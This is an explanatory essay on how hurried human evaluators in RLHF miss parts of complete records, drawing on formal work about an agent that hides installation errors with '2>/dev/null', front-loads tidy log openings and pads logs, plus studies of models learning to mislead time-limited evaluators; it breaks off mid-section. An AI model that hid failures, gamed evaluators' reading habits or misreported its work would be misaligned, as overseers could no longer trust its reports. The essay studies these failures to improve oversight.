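# When evaluators have all the information but too little time or attention to use it

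## How an evaluator with all the information can still see only part of it

Effective partial observability occurs when an evaluator, the person judging an AI system's output, has access to everything needed for the judgment but takes in only part of it for lack of time, attention or care. It can occur, for example, when an evaluator has ten minutes to read a forty-page transcript. This matters because developers rely heavily on evaluators' judgments, both to shape how a model behaves and to decide whether to trust what it has done. The record is everything the evaluator could read to make the judgment, including the answer, the code or the log of actions, and any source material.

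### Where human judgments come in

The best-known use of human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences, usually by showing an evaluator two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what evaluators would prefer. Then they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. They need the reward model because training requires far more scores than people could supply. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, and Lambert now counts it as one part of a longer process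 that also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each output has a score r, and the chance that an evaluator prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives about 88%, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training the reward model uses this formula to infer scores from choices. For each pair, training adjusts the model to reduce −log P(chosen over rejected), which shrinks as the chosen output's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

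The score represents whatever aspects of a response the evaluator is using, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. It does not measure true quality. If an aspect of the work shows only in a part that no evaluator reads, it does not affect their choices or, therefore, the score, unless it correlates with something they do read.

The method was developed on tasks where this problem hardly arose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model of this form to people's choices between video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The clips lasted one to two seconds, so contractors could watch both in full, and they answered the average query in three to five seconds.

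Similar votes are also used to test models. Visitors to the public site Arena compare two models' answers and pick one or declare a tie, and companies ask users the same sort of question inside their products. Human judgment is also used for approval, where a person decides whether a particular action goes ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a programming agent that by default asked users before running a command or changing a file, and the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that people had stopped reading.

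### Partial observability, ordinary and effective

An evaluator observes a situation only partially when what they see fits more than one account of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) represent this with an observation function O, where O(s) is what the evaluator observes when the true state is s. If a good state and a bad state produce the same observation, no evaluator can tell them apart from the observation alone, so the evaluator has to rely on their beliefs about what they didn't see. The paper also gives a formal model of those beliefs.

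*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the ordinary case with a robotic hand. People judged its attempts to grasp an object from two-dimensional images, so they could not tell whether the hand was reaching the object or only blocking their view of it. Training produced a hand that moved into their line of sight instead of towards the object.

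At the end of the same paragraph, Casper and colleagues write that even with full information available, limits on time, attention or care "can result in effective partial observability". They give no example or experiment there, but the idea fits the notation well. In the robot case, the camera determines the observation function. When the evaluator has a complete record, their own reading determines it. If they get through only a hundred lines of a thousand-line record, the function outputs those hundred lines. This function can differ between evaluators, get worse over an afternoon, or change if somebody pays for another hour of reading.

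### One fault, missed for different reasons

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent works overnight, reports success and leaves a log of 1,000 lines, but the transfer cut off the ends of several hundred addresses. In the morning, an evaluator has to judge whether the agent did good work.

The copying program may never have recorded anything about the addresses. In that case, all 1,000 lines look clean, and even reading every line twice wouldn't reveal a problem. The information is missing, so the evaluator needs another source, such as a comparison of the two databases.

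Suppose a program writes warnings on three of its 1,000 lines of output, and an evaluator reads a hundred other lines and stops. This is effective partial observability, because the evaluator could have found the warnings by reading the rest.

Or the evaluator did reach a warning, such as one about a value too long for its column, but mistook it for one of the routine messages that fill such logs. In this case the evaluator didn't understand what the warning meant, and a colleague who knows databases would have helped.

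The verdict is "good work" each time, and a developer who trains on that verdict cannot tell from it which shortfall produced it.

These categories overlap more than the example suggests. With a spare hour, the puzzled evaluator could have looked the warning up, so some lack of understanding is really lack of time. Casper and colleagues note that the needed information may be available in principle to somebody willing to do extensive research, yet out of reach in practice. More time is not always enough, since they also cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in summaries. Whether information is missing or just unread also depends on how much one counts as part of the record. If the evaluator had access to both databases, the shortened addresses were in the record all along, and even though the log didn't show the problem, the evaluator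 had information they hadn't read.

### A thousand lines, a hundred read

Take the log with three warnings and an evaluator who picks 100 lines at random. The chance of missing all three is

$$\frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{899}{999} \times \frac{898}{998} \approx 0.73$$

So an evaluator who reads a tenth of the log approves the faulty work about 73% of the time. The evaluator must read a little over 200 lines to have a 50% chance of seeing at least one warning, and about 630 lines for a 95% chance.

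An evaluator who starts at the top and stops at line 100 will miss warnings on lines 412, 640 and 871 every time.

If the warnings are equally likely to be anywhere in the log, a single evaluator who reads the first 100 lines has the same 73% chance of missing them as one who reads 100 lines at random. Random selection is better when several evaluators read the same log. Ten people who all start at the top read the same 100 lines, so the chance that they all miss the warnings is still 73%. If they each pick their own 100 lines at random, it falls to about 4% (0.73 to the tenth power).

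The same thing happens in preference data. Suppose evaluators compare the faulty log with a clean one that is otherwise just as good. Those who see a warning pick the clean log, and the rest choose at random. With random reading, the clean log gets the votes of the 27% who noticed a warning plus half of the remaining 73%, or about 64% in total. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a lead of about 0.56. The lead would be much larger if evaluators read everything, but it still favors the right log. With top-down reading, the votes split evenly and the lead is zero. More votes would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer to the lead that full reading would produce.

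Random oversights can make evaluators prefer the worse action, as an example from Casper and colleagues shows. Evaluators always recognise an action of type A as worth 1. They recognise an action of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and mistake it for worth 0 in the other 60%. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth more on average, and collecting more comparisons only confirms the wrong order. Random misses can be relied on to average out only when they leave evaluators indifferent. That was true in the log example, where an evaluator who missed the warnings had no reason to prefer either log, so the misses only weakened the signal. Here, a miss gives the evaluator a reason to choose the worse action.

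Developers have long allowed for some evaluator error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that the human will prefer a given clip can never exceed 95%. This is a sensible way to model accidental errors, but it cannot represent a whole workforce that stops reading at line 100, because random answers favour no part of the record over any other. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the general effect of limited time and attention as "not just random noise around a fixed reward".

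There is reason to expect that real evaluators share blind spots, though this is an empirical question. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them all the same incentive to cut corners. The quickest shortcut is likely to be the same for everyone. Casper and colleagues also warn that mistakes can be correlated across evaluators. Lambert's list of common biases in preference data includes one in which the beginning of an answer has a disproportionate influence on the choice, roughly as it does for the top-down reader.

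### What training does with a shared shortcut

Reinforcement learning produces many variations of a behaviour and strengthens those that score higher. Suppose the database agent sometimes opens its log with a tidy plan and a row of passed checks, and sometimes puts the effort into the transfer itself. Evaluators who read from the top prefer the tidy openings, so the reward model learns to score them highly and training moves the agent towards them. Care taken after line 100 doesn't raise the reward, and lowers it if the opening suffers as a result. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, but only if the unread part is predictable. Evaluators could make it unpredictable by choosing at random which parts of the log to read.

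Something close to this seems to have happened early in the history of RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. The evaluators were contract labelers who could see the source text, which was at most 500 tokens (a few hundred words). They picked the best of four summaries at a time, partly so that they could make several judgments from one reading of the source. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying.

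After training, the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. By majority vote of three, labelers preferred the model's summary to the human-written one in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. A simple baseline that copied the first three sentences beat the human-written summaries even more often, in 97% and 89% of comparisons respectively.

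Ziegler and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why labelers favored copied sentences. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, so labelers were right to reward it. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and found the copying model accurate in 26 Reddit cases and 29 news cases, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they did not think accuracy explained why labelers would rank copied sentences so far above human-written summaries. The second reason is that copying is very easy to check, so labelers who mainly checked for it could work quickly. They would only have to find the summary's sentences in the source, without judging whether those sentences were the important ones.

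This is an inference, since nobody recorded what the labelers read. At least one other explanation is possible. The labelers saw sources cut to 500 tokens, so a human summary of a longer article could have contained true statements that looked unsupported. If the inference is right, though, effective partial observability can arise even when the record is only a few hundred words long, as long as evaluators have a reason to hurry. Testing may also fail to catch the problem. Labelers from the same company supplied both the training choices and the final comparisons, so a shortcut that raised the scores in training would also raise them in the test. Ziegler and colleagues themselves called this arrangement "perilous".

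### Can better practice fix it?

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into two groups. A tractable problem is one that better practice could address within RLHF. A fundamental problem is one that only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome. They call the distinction soft and give their reasons entry by entry. Several entries bear on an evaluator who cannot read everything:

| Problem | Label | Reason |
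| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks can address them, though nothing removes them entirely |
| Partial observability | Tractable | Developers can give evaluators all the information that the model itself observes, though presenting it comprehensibly may be hard |
| Poor judgment on difficult tasks | Fundamental | Human intelligence and cognitive capacity are limited |
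| Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples, such as long conversations, take more effort |

The remedy for partial observability is to give the evaluator more information, so adding a second camera is the right fix for the robotic hand. More information doesn't help the evaluator with the 1,000-line log, who already has everything, and it can even do harm. If the developer responds to a missed fault by adding another 2,000 lines of detail, an evaluator who reads 100 lines now covers about 3% of the log instead of 10%.

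The remedy for careless mistakes works better. A developer can pay by the hour instead of by the example, or have a second person start at line 500. For one log of 1,000 lines, or an article of 500 tokens, this is probably enough, and it is fair to call the problem "tractable". But quality checks need someone who has read more of the record than the evaluator did, and that person's time costs money too. The label therefore fits poorly with the last row of the table, which classes the shortage of resources for good feedback as fundamental. The classification can be defended because more spending lowers the rate of careless mistakes, while some other errors are ones that no amount of spending can reduce. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that the entry on careless mistakes is marginal.

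Another of their entries is harder to reconcile with the tractable label. They class the problem that evaluators can be misled as fundamental, because human fallibility cannot be fully overcome, "especially against optimization pressure from the learned policy" (the model in training). A quality check might find that evaluators miss 2% of faults in ordinary logs. Once training has favoured logs whose faults lie where evaluators do not look, that figure is no longer much of a guide to how many faults they miss.

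Records are also getting longer. Lang and colleagues observe that as language-model assistants take on more complex tasks, people need more and more time to evaluate all of a model's behaviour. Better working conditions can help an evaluator read 1,000 lines instead of 100, but not a million, however well that person understands each one. At that length, the limit on reading begins to look as fundamental as the limit on understanding.

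## The installation log: a formal model of partly observed behaviour

Lang and colleagues built a formal model to study how training affects an agent whose evaluator sees only part of its behaviour. In their two main examples, which are deliberately simple, an agent installs software and an evaluator judges the agent from a log of a few lines. The evaluator reads the whole log, so they miss only what it leaves out. The model is therefore about missing information, and only some of its results apply when the log contains the information but the evaluator doesn't read it.

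### An agent that hides its errors

In the first example, the agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computation. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop. It can also try to install CUDA, which writes either a success message or an error message to the log. Or it can add `2>/dev/null` to the installation command to discard error messages, so that the log shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

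Suppose the evaluator sees a log that mentions the drivers and nothing else. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. Each course of events has a return, meaning its total value to the evaluator, and r is an extra penalty for hiding a failure:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Content of the log | Return as it looks to the evaluator |
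| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stops | 1 | Drivers only | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| installs CUDA, with or without the suffix | 11 | Drivers and CUDA | 11 |
| fails to install CUDA and shows the error | −4 | Drivers and an error | −4 |
| fails to install CUDA and hides the error | −4 − r | Drivers only | 1 − h(5 + r) |

Hiding a failure and stopping leave the same log, so they have to look equally good to the evaluator. The evaluator averages over the two possibilities, which gives (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r), or 1 − h(5 + r).

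A successful installation looks the same with or without the suffix, so the suffix only matters when the installation fails. Training therefore favours hiding if a hidden failure looks better than a visible one:

$$1 - h(5 + r) > -4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent is concealing a failure still rewards the concealment, because an error message would confirm a failure, while silence leaves a 20% chance that nothing went wrong. The threshold drops as the evaluator minds concealment more, to 50% when r is 5 and 20% when r is 20. In simulations with an artificial evaluator and a 50% chance of a successful installation, the behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

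More suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, because an attempt loses more on average than it gains. But training never selects stopping, at any value of h, because an attempt with hidden errors always looks better. It either succeeds, which looks excellent, or leaves the same silent log as stopping. The agent hides its errors when the evaluator has too little suspicion, and enough suspicion only makes it openly attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure now looks better than silence.

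### What training maximises

The same steps work for any task. Take a history s, the full sequence of states that the agent's environment passes through. Its true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards of those states. The evaluator sees only the observation O(s) and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each history s′ that could lie behind the observation. Averaging the true returns over that belief gives the return as it looks to the evaluator:

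$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

When the evaluator compares two histories, s and s′, they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with G_obs as the score. The log-odds that they prefer s to s′ therefore equal G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′), apart from a scaling constant. Ordinary RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of what really happened, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs, up to an added constant. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximises the average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. The developer wanted the policy with the highest average true return, J.

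This evaluator is much more careful than a real one, since they consider every history that fits the log and compute an expected value. Lang and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

The evaluator's belief stays the same while the agent changes, and this matters a great deal. An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, so J_obs would equal J. This would hold even if they skipped the log, since they would already know how often this agent hides a failed installation. A real evaluator's idea of what silence in the log means comes from somewhere else, perhaps from earlier and more honest agents, and training can exploit the difference between that idea and the current agent's behaviour.

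The evaluator can't always fix this by voting differently. In another of the paper's examples, a good outcome and a bad outcome look identical, and the agent can produce the bad one more reliably. If the evaluator votes for that appearance, training selects the more reliable way to produce it, which leads to the bad outcome. If they vote against it, they get neither. No voting rule trains the agent to aim for the good outcome.

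### Overestimation and underestimation

The gap between apparent and true return can go in either direction. The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A single history can have only one of these errors, but a policy that leads to many histories can have a positive average for both.

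A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. In the CUDA example, suppose the chance of success is 50%, the suspicion h is 50% and the penalty r is 1. Attempting the installation openly is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth 3.5. Attempting it with hidden errors is worth 3 on average but appears to be worth 4.5, so the overestimation error is 1.5. Under this definition, the behaviour is deceptive because it systematically produces false beliefs and scores better for doing so, regardless of what the agent wants or knows.

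Overjustification is a lower average underestimation error combined with a lower true value J. This is less obviously a failure, because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps. If they spend the full hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but this is a worse use of the hour.

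The second installation example shows how training can produce this. The agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the installer prints only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can instead turn on verbose logging, which proves the installation worked but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not see.

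Counting from the point at which Python is in place, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r, a visible failure −1, and stopping 0. Let d be the probability that the evaluator gives to a quiet success when the log is silent about NumPy. A silent log then looks worth 5d. If the installation succeeds with probability p, a verbose attempt looks worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p). Training selects stopping when

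$$d > \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

and verbose logging when d is lower than that. With p at 50% and r at 1, the threshold is 30%. If the evaluator's trust is above 30%, the agent stops after Python and gets credit for an installation that it never attempted. If it is below 30%, the agent fills the log with detail.

The right choice is the quiet installation, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one. Training never selects it because it looks exactly like stopping when it succeeds and produces an error message that stopping would have avoided when it fails. The simulations mostly matched this threshold too, except in four cases where the agent logged verbosely and the theory predicted stopping.

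### Why one of the two has to happen

Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal according to RLHF but not according to the true return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select (Theorem 4.5). The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same history always gives the evaluator the same observation.

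The reason is an identity. For any history, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is simply the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over the histories that a policy produces gives

$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

When the policy that RLHF selects replaces the truly optimal one, J_obs goes up and J goes down, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow by the same amount, so average overestimation must rise or average underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation with a lower J is called overjustification. In the NumPy example, the agent that stops and collects credit shows both.

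This is mostly bookkeeping. A developer can't use it to predict how often the two optimal policies will differ, or how much value will be lost when they do. It also doesn't mean that training selects behaviour because the evaluator misjudges it. In one of the paper's examples, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so training selects a mediocre action that is a little better than it looks. In another, the evaluator overestimates the selected action, but it is still the best one available.

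The identity has a more familiar form when answers are either right or wrong and evaluators either accept or reject them. If a right answer has value 1 and a wrong one 0, J is the share of answers that are right and J_obs is the share that evaluators accept. Average overestimation is the share that are wrong but accepted (false positives), and average underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises the acceptance rate without making more answers right, evaluators must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Experiments with evaluators working under time limits have measured these rates on trained models.

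The gap can widen even while the true value rises. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs seem to be getting better at making their work look good and useful faster than they are getting better at the work itself, especially where the work is hard to check. This is an impression from using the systems, not a measurement. If it is right, J_obs is rising faster than J, so overestimation is growing relative to underestimation.

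### Telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator believes

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong here because it treats the evaluator's choice as a response to what happened rather than to what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a learning algorithm could recover if it knew the evaluator's belief exactly.

The matrix **B** represents the evaluator's beliefs, with one row for each possible observation and one column for each history. Multiplying **B** by the vector of true returns gives the return the evaluator expects given each observation. The algorithm can learn these expected returns from the evaluator's choices, up to a constant, and must then infer the true returns. It may not be able to, because different true returns can produce the same expected returns. The kernel of **B** is the set of changes to the true returns that leave every expected return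 the same, because they average to zero under every belief the evaluator might hold.

Some of these changes are impossible for another reason. A return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so an algorithm can't change the return of one history without changing the return of others that share its states. Let im Γ be the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. What remains uncertain is the overlap,

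$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. Their Theorem 5.2 states that even unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator determine the return function only up to an added constant and an element of this overlap.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log with or without the suffix. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, their choices determine only the average of the two returns. The true returns are 11 and 11, but returns of 111 with the suffix and −89 without it would produce the same choices. An algorithm that inferred the second pair would train the agent to add the suffix every time, even with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs.

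The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The evaluator confuses only a quiet success with stopping after Python, and every state in the history where the agent stops also occurs in histories the evaluator can identify with certainty. Comparisons involving those histories determine the value of stopping, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the average.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with the belief-aware method on four versions of the examples, all with a penalty r of 1:

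| Task, chance of success and evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware method | Truly best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50%, suspects a hidden failure with probability 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
| CUDA, 10%, suspects a hidden failure with probability 90% | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50%, assumes a quiet success with probability 90% | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
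| NumPy, 50%, assumes a quiet success with probability 10% | Logs verbosely | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three cases out of four, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because in the second CUDA case their theory still leaves the return function ambiguous and the algorithm happened to pick a harmless version. The tests used an artificial evaluator instead of people, and the algorithm received that evaluator's exact belief matrix and its exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories. The results are therefore a proof of concept for cases where evaluators' beliefs are already known, and finding out those beliefs is the hard part.

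When the return function is ambiguous, the belief-aware method can do worse than ordinary RLHF. If two equally poor actions look the same and a third, better action looks different, ordinary RLHF picks the third. The belief-aware method learns only the average value of the two poor actions, so it could infer a return function that rates one of them above the third.

Nobody will ever know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so it matters what happens when the belief matrix is slightly wrong. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the matrix is at most ρ, for small enough ρ, the inferred return function G̃ satisfies

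$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q$$

where Q depends only on the belief matrix restricted to the possible return functions. Small errors in the belief model therefore lead to small errors in the result. But Q can be very large if the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish between two return functions, and the bound doesn't apply at all where there is ambiguity, as in the CUDA example.

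### Evaluators who have the whole record

Leon Lang, the paper's first author, told other researchers online that it dealt only with evaluators who can't see everything that happened. He said he hoped later work would connect it to limits on time and expertise.

One researcher replied that the formalism should be just as useful for evaluators who have the information but are limited in their ability to evaluate it as for those who lack it. He also suggested building the model on features of a history, some of which the evaluator fails to observe. Lang answered that the formalism he was then developing covered an evaluator who "understands less" than the AI, and that features were very close to what he was working on.

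Lang and Forré (2025) developed such a model in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the agent moved all the records and whether the addresses are intact, rather than assigning a probability to every possible history, which would be unrealistic with a thousand-line log. Each history has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator values each feature to some degree. The true return is the sum of strength times value over all features.

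The evaluator's beliefs about the features can be wrong even when they have the complete history. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who can read the whole text of an attempted mathematical proof but may not be competent to determine whether it is correct. The formal model doesn't depend on why the belief is false, so it applies equally when the evaluator lacks time rather than competence.

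In the database example, the evaluator reads 100 lines of a log, misses the warnings about shortened addresses and approves the work. Suppose they value the moved records at 5 and intact addresses at 5. The work is worth 5, but they judge it to be worth 10 because they believe it has both features. Ordinary RLHF would learn that work with shortened addresses is worth 10. An algorithm given this evaluator's beliefs could correctly learn from the same approval that intact addresses are good.

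Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the return function. One sufficient condition is that the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they judge, vary enough to cover the combinations of features possible in the environment. An evaluator who never reads as far as the addresses and always assumes they are intact doesn't meet this condition. The assumption adds the same amount to their estimate of every log's value, so it cancels out of every comparison, and no number of votes would show how much they care about addresses. If they read some logs thoroughly enough to notice bad addresses, their votes on those logs could supply the missing information.

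In practice, nobody has a list of the features that a given evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A belief model covers the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. Its features can be quite different from the evaluator's, as long as some linear translation connects the two sets and is consistent with what the evaluator believes about each observation. A covering model that is also complete can be used in place of the true model to infer the return.

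They suggest that foundation models, large models trained on broad data, might provide such features. The idea draws on research with sparse autoencoders, which linearly translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. If a foundation model's internal features include everything that evaluators care about, developers could use an adapted version as a covering belief model without writing down the evaluators' concepts. The proposal is preliminary and untested. For hurried evaluators, the adapted model would also have to represent what a person believes after skimming a record, rather than what they would believe after reading it.

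### Lines that nobody read

A hurried evaluator who always reads exactly the first 100 lines fits easily into the original model. Lang and colleagues define their observation function on one state at a time, while whether this evaluator sees a line depends on its position in the log. But their proof only requires that the whole history determine the whole observation, which it does here. Theorem 4.5 therefore applies, and training leads to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both whenever it settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal.

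Most people don't skim this consistently, though. The argument that RLHF learns G_obs no longer holds when observations are random, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The Bradley–Terry formula isn't linear, so averaging the choices of people who saw different things gives a different result from a choice based on the average of what they saw.

The difference can be large in the log with three warnings, where about 27% of random readers find at least one. If those readers judge the faulty log to be 4 points worse than a clean log and the rest see no difference, the average apparent difference is about 1.1, which would correspond to 75% of votes for the clean log. The actual share is 63%, from which the reward model infers a difference of about 0.54. If the fault were ten times as serious, the average apparent difference would rise to about 11, but the inferred difference would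 only reach 0.56, because the 73% who missed the warnings would still vote at random. The inferred difference therefore barely reflects how serious the fault is. Statistical models of inattentive choices try to describe this dilution directly.

So Theorem 4.5 doesn't apply to random skimming as it stands. But a weaker result does, because the lemma behind the theorem doesn't assume deterministic observations. If one policy has a higher J_obs than another and a lower J, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, however randomly the evaluator reads. The developer loses the guarantee that RLHF maximises J_obs, so training could settle on a policy that doesn't even look best on average.

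Readers also decide what to read as they go along. If they notice an odd line, they will probably look harder at the next fifty, and if they see "all checks passed" at the top, they may stop there. In the original model, what the evaluator sees of one state doesn't depend on what they saw of another. A single function from the complete record to the lines someone reads could represent these habits, but it would describe the reader as much as the record, and it could change during training as evaluators get used to the agent. The model keeps both the observation function and the belief fixed. It also excludes agents that influence observations directly, although an agent that writes its own log usually writes the "all checks passed" line itself.

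In the NumPy example, the evaluator reads the whole log, so verbose logging informs them and its only drawback is that they dislike the length. But if the database agent padded its log with the 2,000 extra lines imagined earlier, a random reader's chance of finding a warning would fall from 27% to 10%. Verbose logging was overjustification when the evaluator read everything, but for a hurried evaluator the same behaviour can be deceptive inflation. A developer therefore can't classify a behaviour from the log without knowing how people read it.

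Random observations are less of a problem for the remedy than for the theorem. Lang and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that doesn't know what the evaluator observed, only how likely each observation was. In their example there are two actions, and the evaluator sees the correct one two times out of three and the wrong one otherwise. The evaluator knows these odds and adjusts their belief to account for them, so the algorithm can recover the exact difference in value between the actions from the votes. But when observations are deterministic and make two histories look alike, the belief matrix always has a non-trivial kernel, and the algorithm has to rely on the structure of the rewards to resolve the ambiguity.

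This is another reason to prefer evaluators who read at random over evaluators who all start at the top. Random reading helps only if the developer knows the reading pattern, and not every random pattern preserves enough information. An interface that opened a log section by section could record which parts each person had opened, but not whether they were paying attention.

Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgments based on full observation, which take more effort to collect, with many based on partial observation. When the record is complete, unlike the installation log, full observation only takes more reading. A developer could ask evaluators to judge a sample of logs at their usual speed, then judge the same logs again after reading every line. To the extent that people understand what they read the second time, the difference between the two judgments directly measures the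 overestimation or underestimation error.

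## Readers with three minutes and programmers with ten

Researchers can find out how much people miss when they hurry by giving the same questions to hurried and unhurried readers. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY* while building a test of whether language models understand long texts. They wanted questions that people could not answer by skimming, so they tested how well people did when they only had time to skim.

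### Forty seconds with the text

The texts were mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles, averaging 5,159 tokens. Freelance writers read each one in full and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about it. Pang and colleagues then had a pool of 45 annotators, all of whom had passed a reading test, answer the questions under two rules.

Under the timed rule, annotators could study the question and options for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button to open the text and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. After that the text disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to answer. Under the untimed rule, they read the whole text carefully and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

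Timed annotators chose the right answer 48.2% of the time and untimed annotators 91.2%. When three new untimed annotators voted on each question in a sample of 367, the majority was right 93.5% of the time. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the raw figures flatter the skimmers. If an annotator either finds the answer, with probability k, or guesses among the four options, their accuracy a is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

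This gives a k of about 31% for the timed annotators and 88% for the untimed ones. Everyone could open the same text, so most of that difference comes from time. (The untimed annotators also earned a larger bonus for each right answer, so time was not quite the only difference.)

The gap would probably be smaller if the questions hadn't been designed to defeat skimming. The question writers earned a bonus for each clear question that most timed annotators got wrong. Timed accuracy also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because annotators found better ways to search. However, they may have answered some questions correctly without using the text. A language model trained on thousands of similar questions scored 43.3% when given only the questions and options.

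Skimmers seem to have failed mainly because they did not find the right part of the text. Untimed annotators also estimated how much of the passage each question required. For questions that most skimmers got wrong, 26.1% of the ratings were "at least a third of the passage" or higher, compared with 21.7% for the easier questions. Most of the hard questions therefore depended on a fairly small part of the text, just as the verdict on the database log depended on three warnings in a thousand lines.

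### Three minutes for a model's answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used these texts to test whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Their evaluators had the whole text but only three minutes for each judgment.

Three minutes is not enough to read one of these texts. By Pang and colleagues' counts, a token is about three quarters of a word, so the average text has about 3,900 words. At 250 words a minute, a rough figure for ordinary prose, an adult would need between 15 and 16 minutes to read it. In three minutes, an evaluator would read 750 words, or 19% of the text. A fast reader at 400 words a minute would read 31%, and finishing in time would require almost 1,300 words a minute. The real share is lower, because evaluators must also read the question, the options and the model's argument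 in those three minutes.

Wen and colleagues cut the options to two, the right answer and the wrong answer that annotators had found most tempting. The model had to pick one and argue for it. A second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model's program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

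The models were Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, both small open models. Each first learned to imitate examples of the task and then went through RLHF, with the reward coming from a different source in each of three runs:

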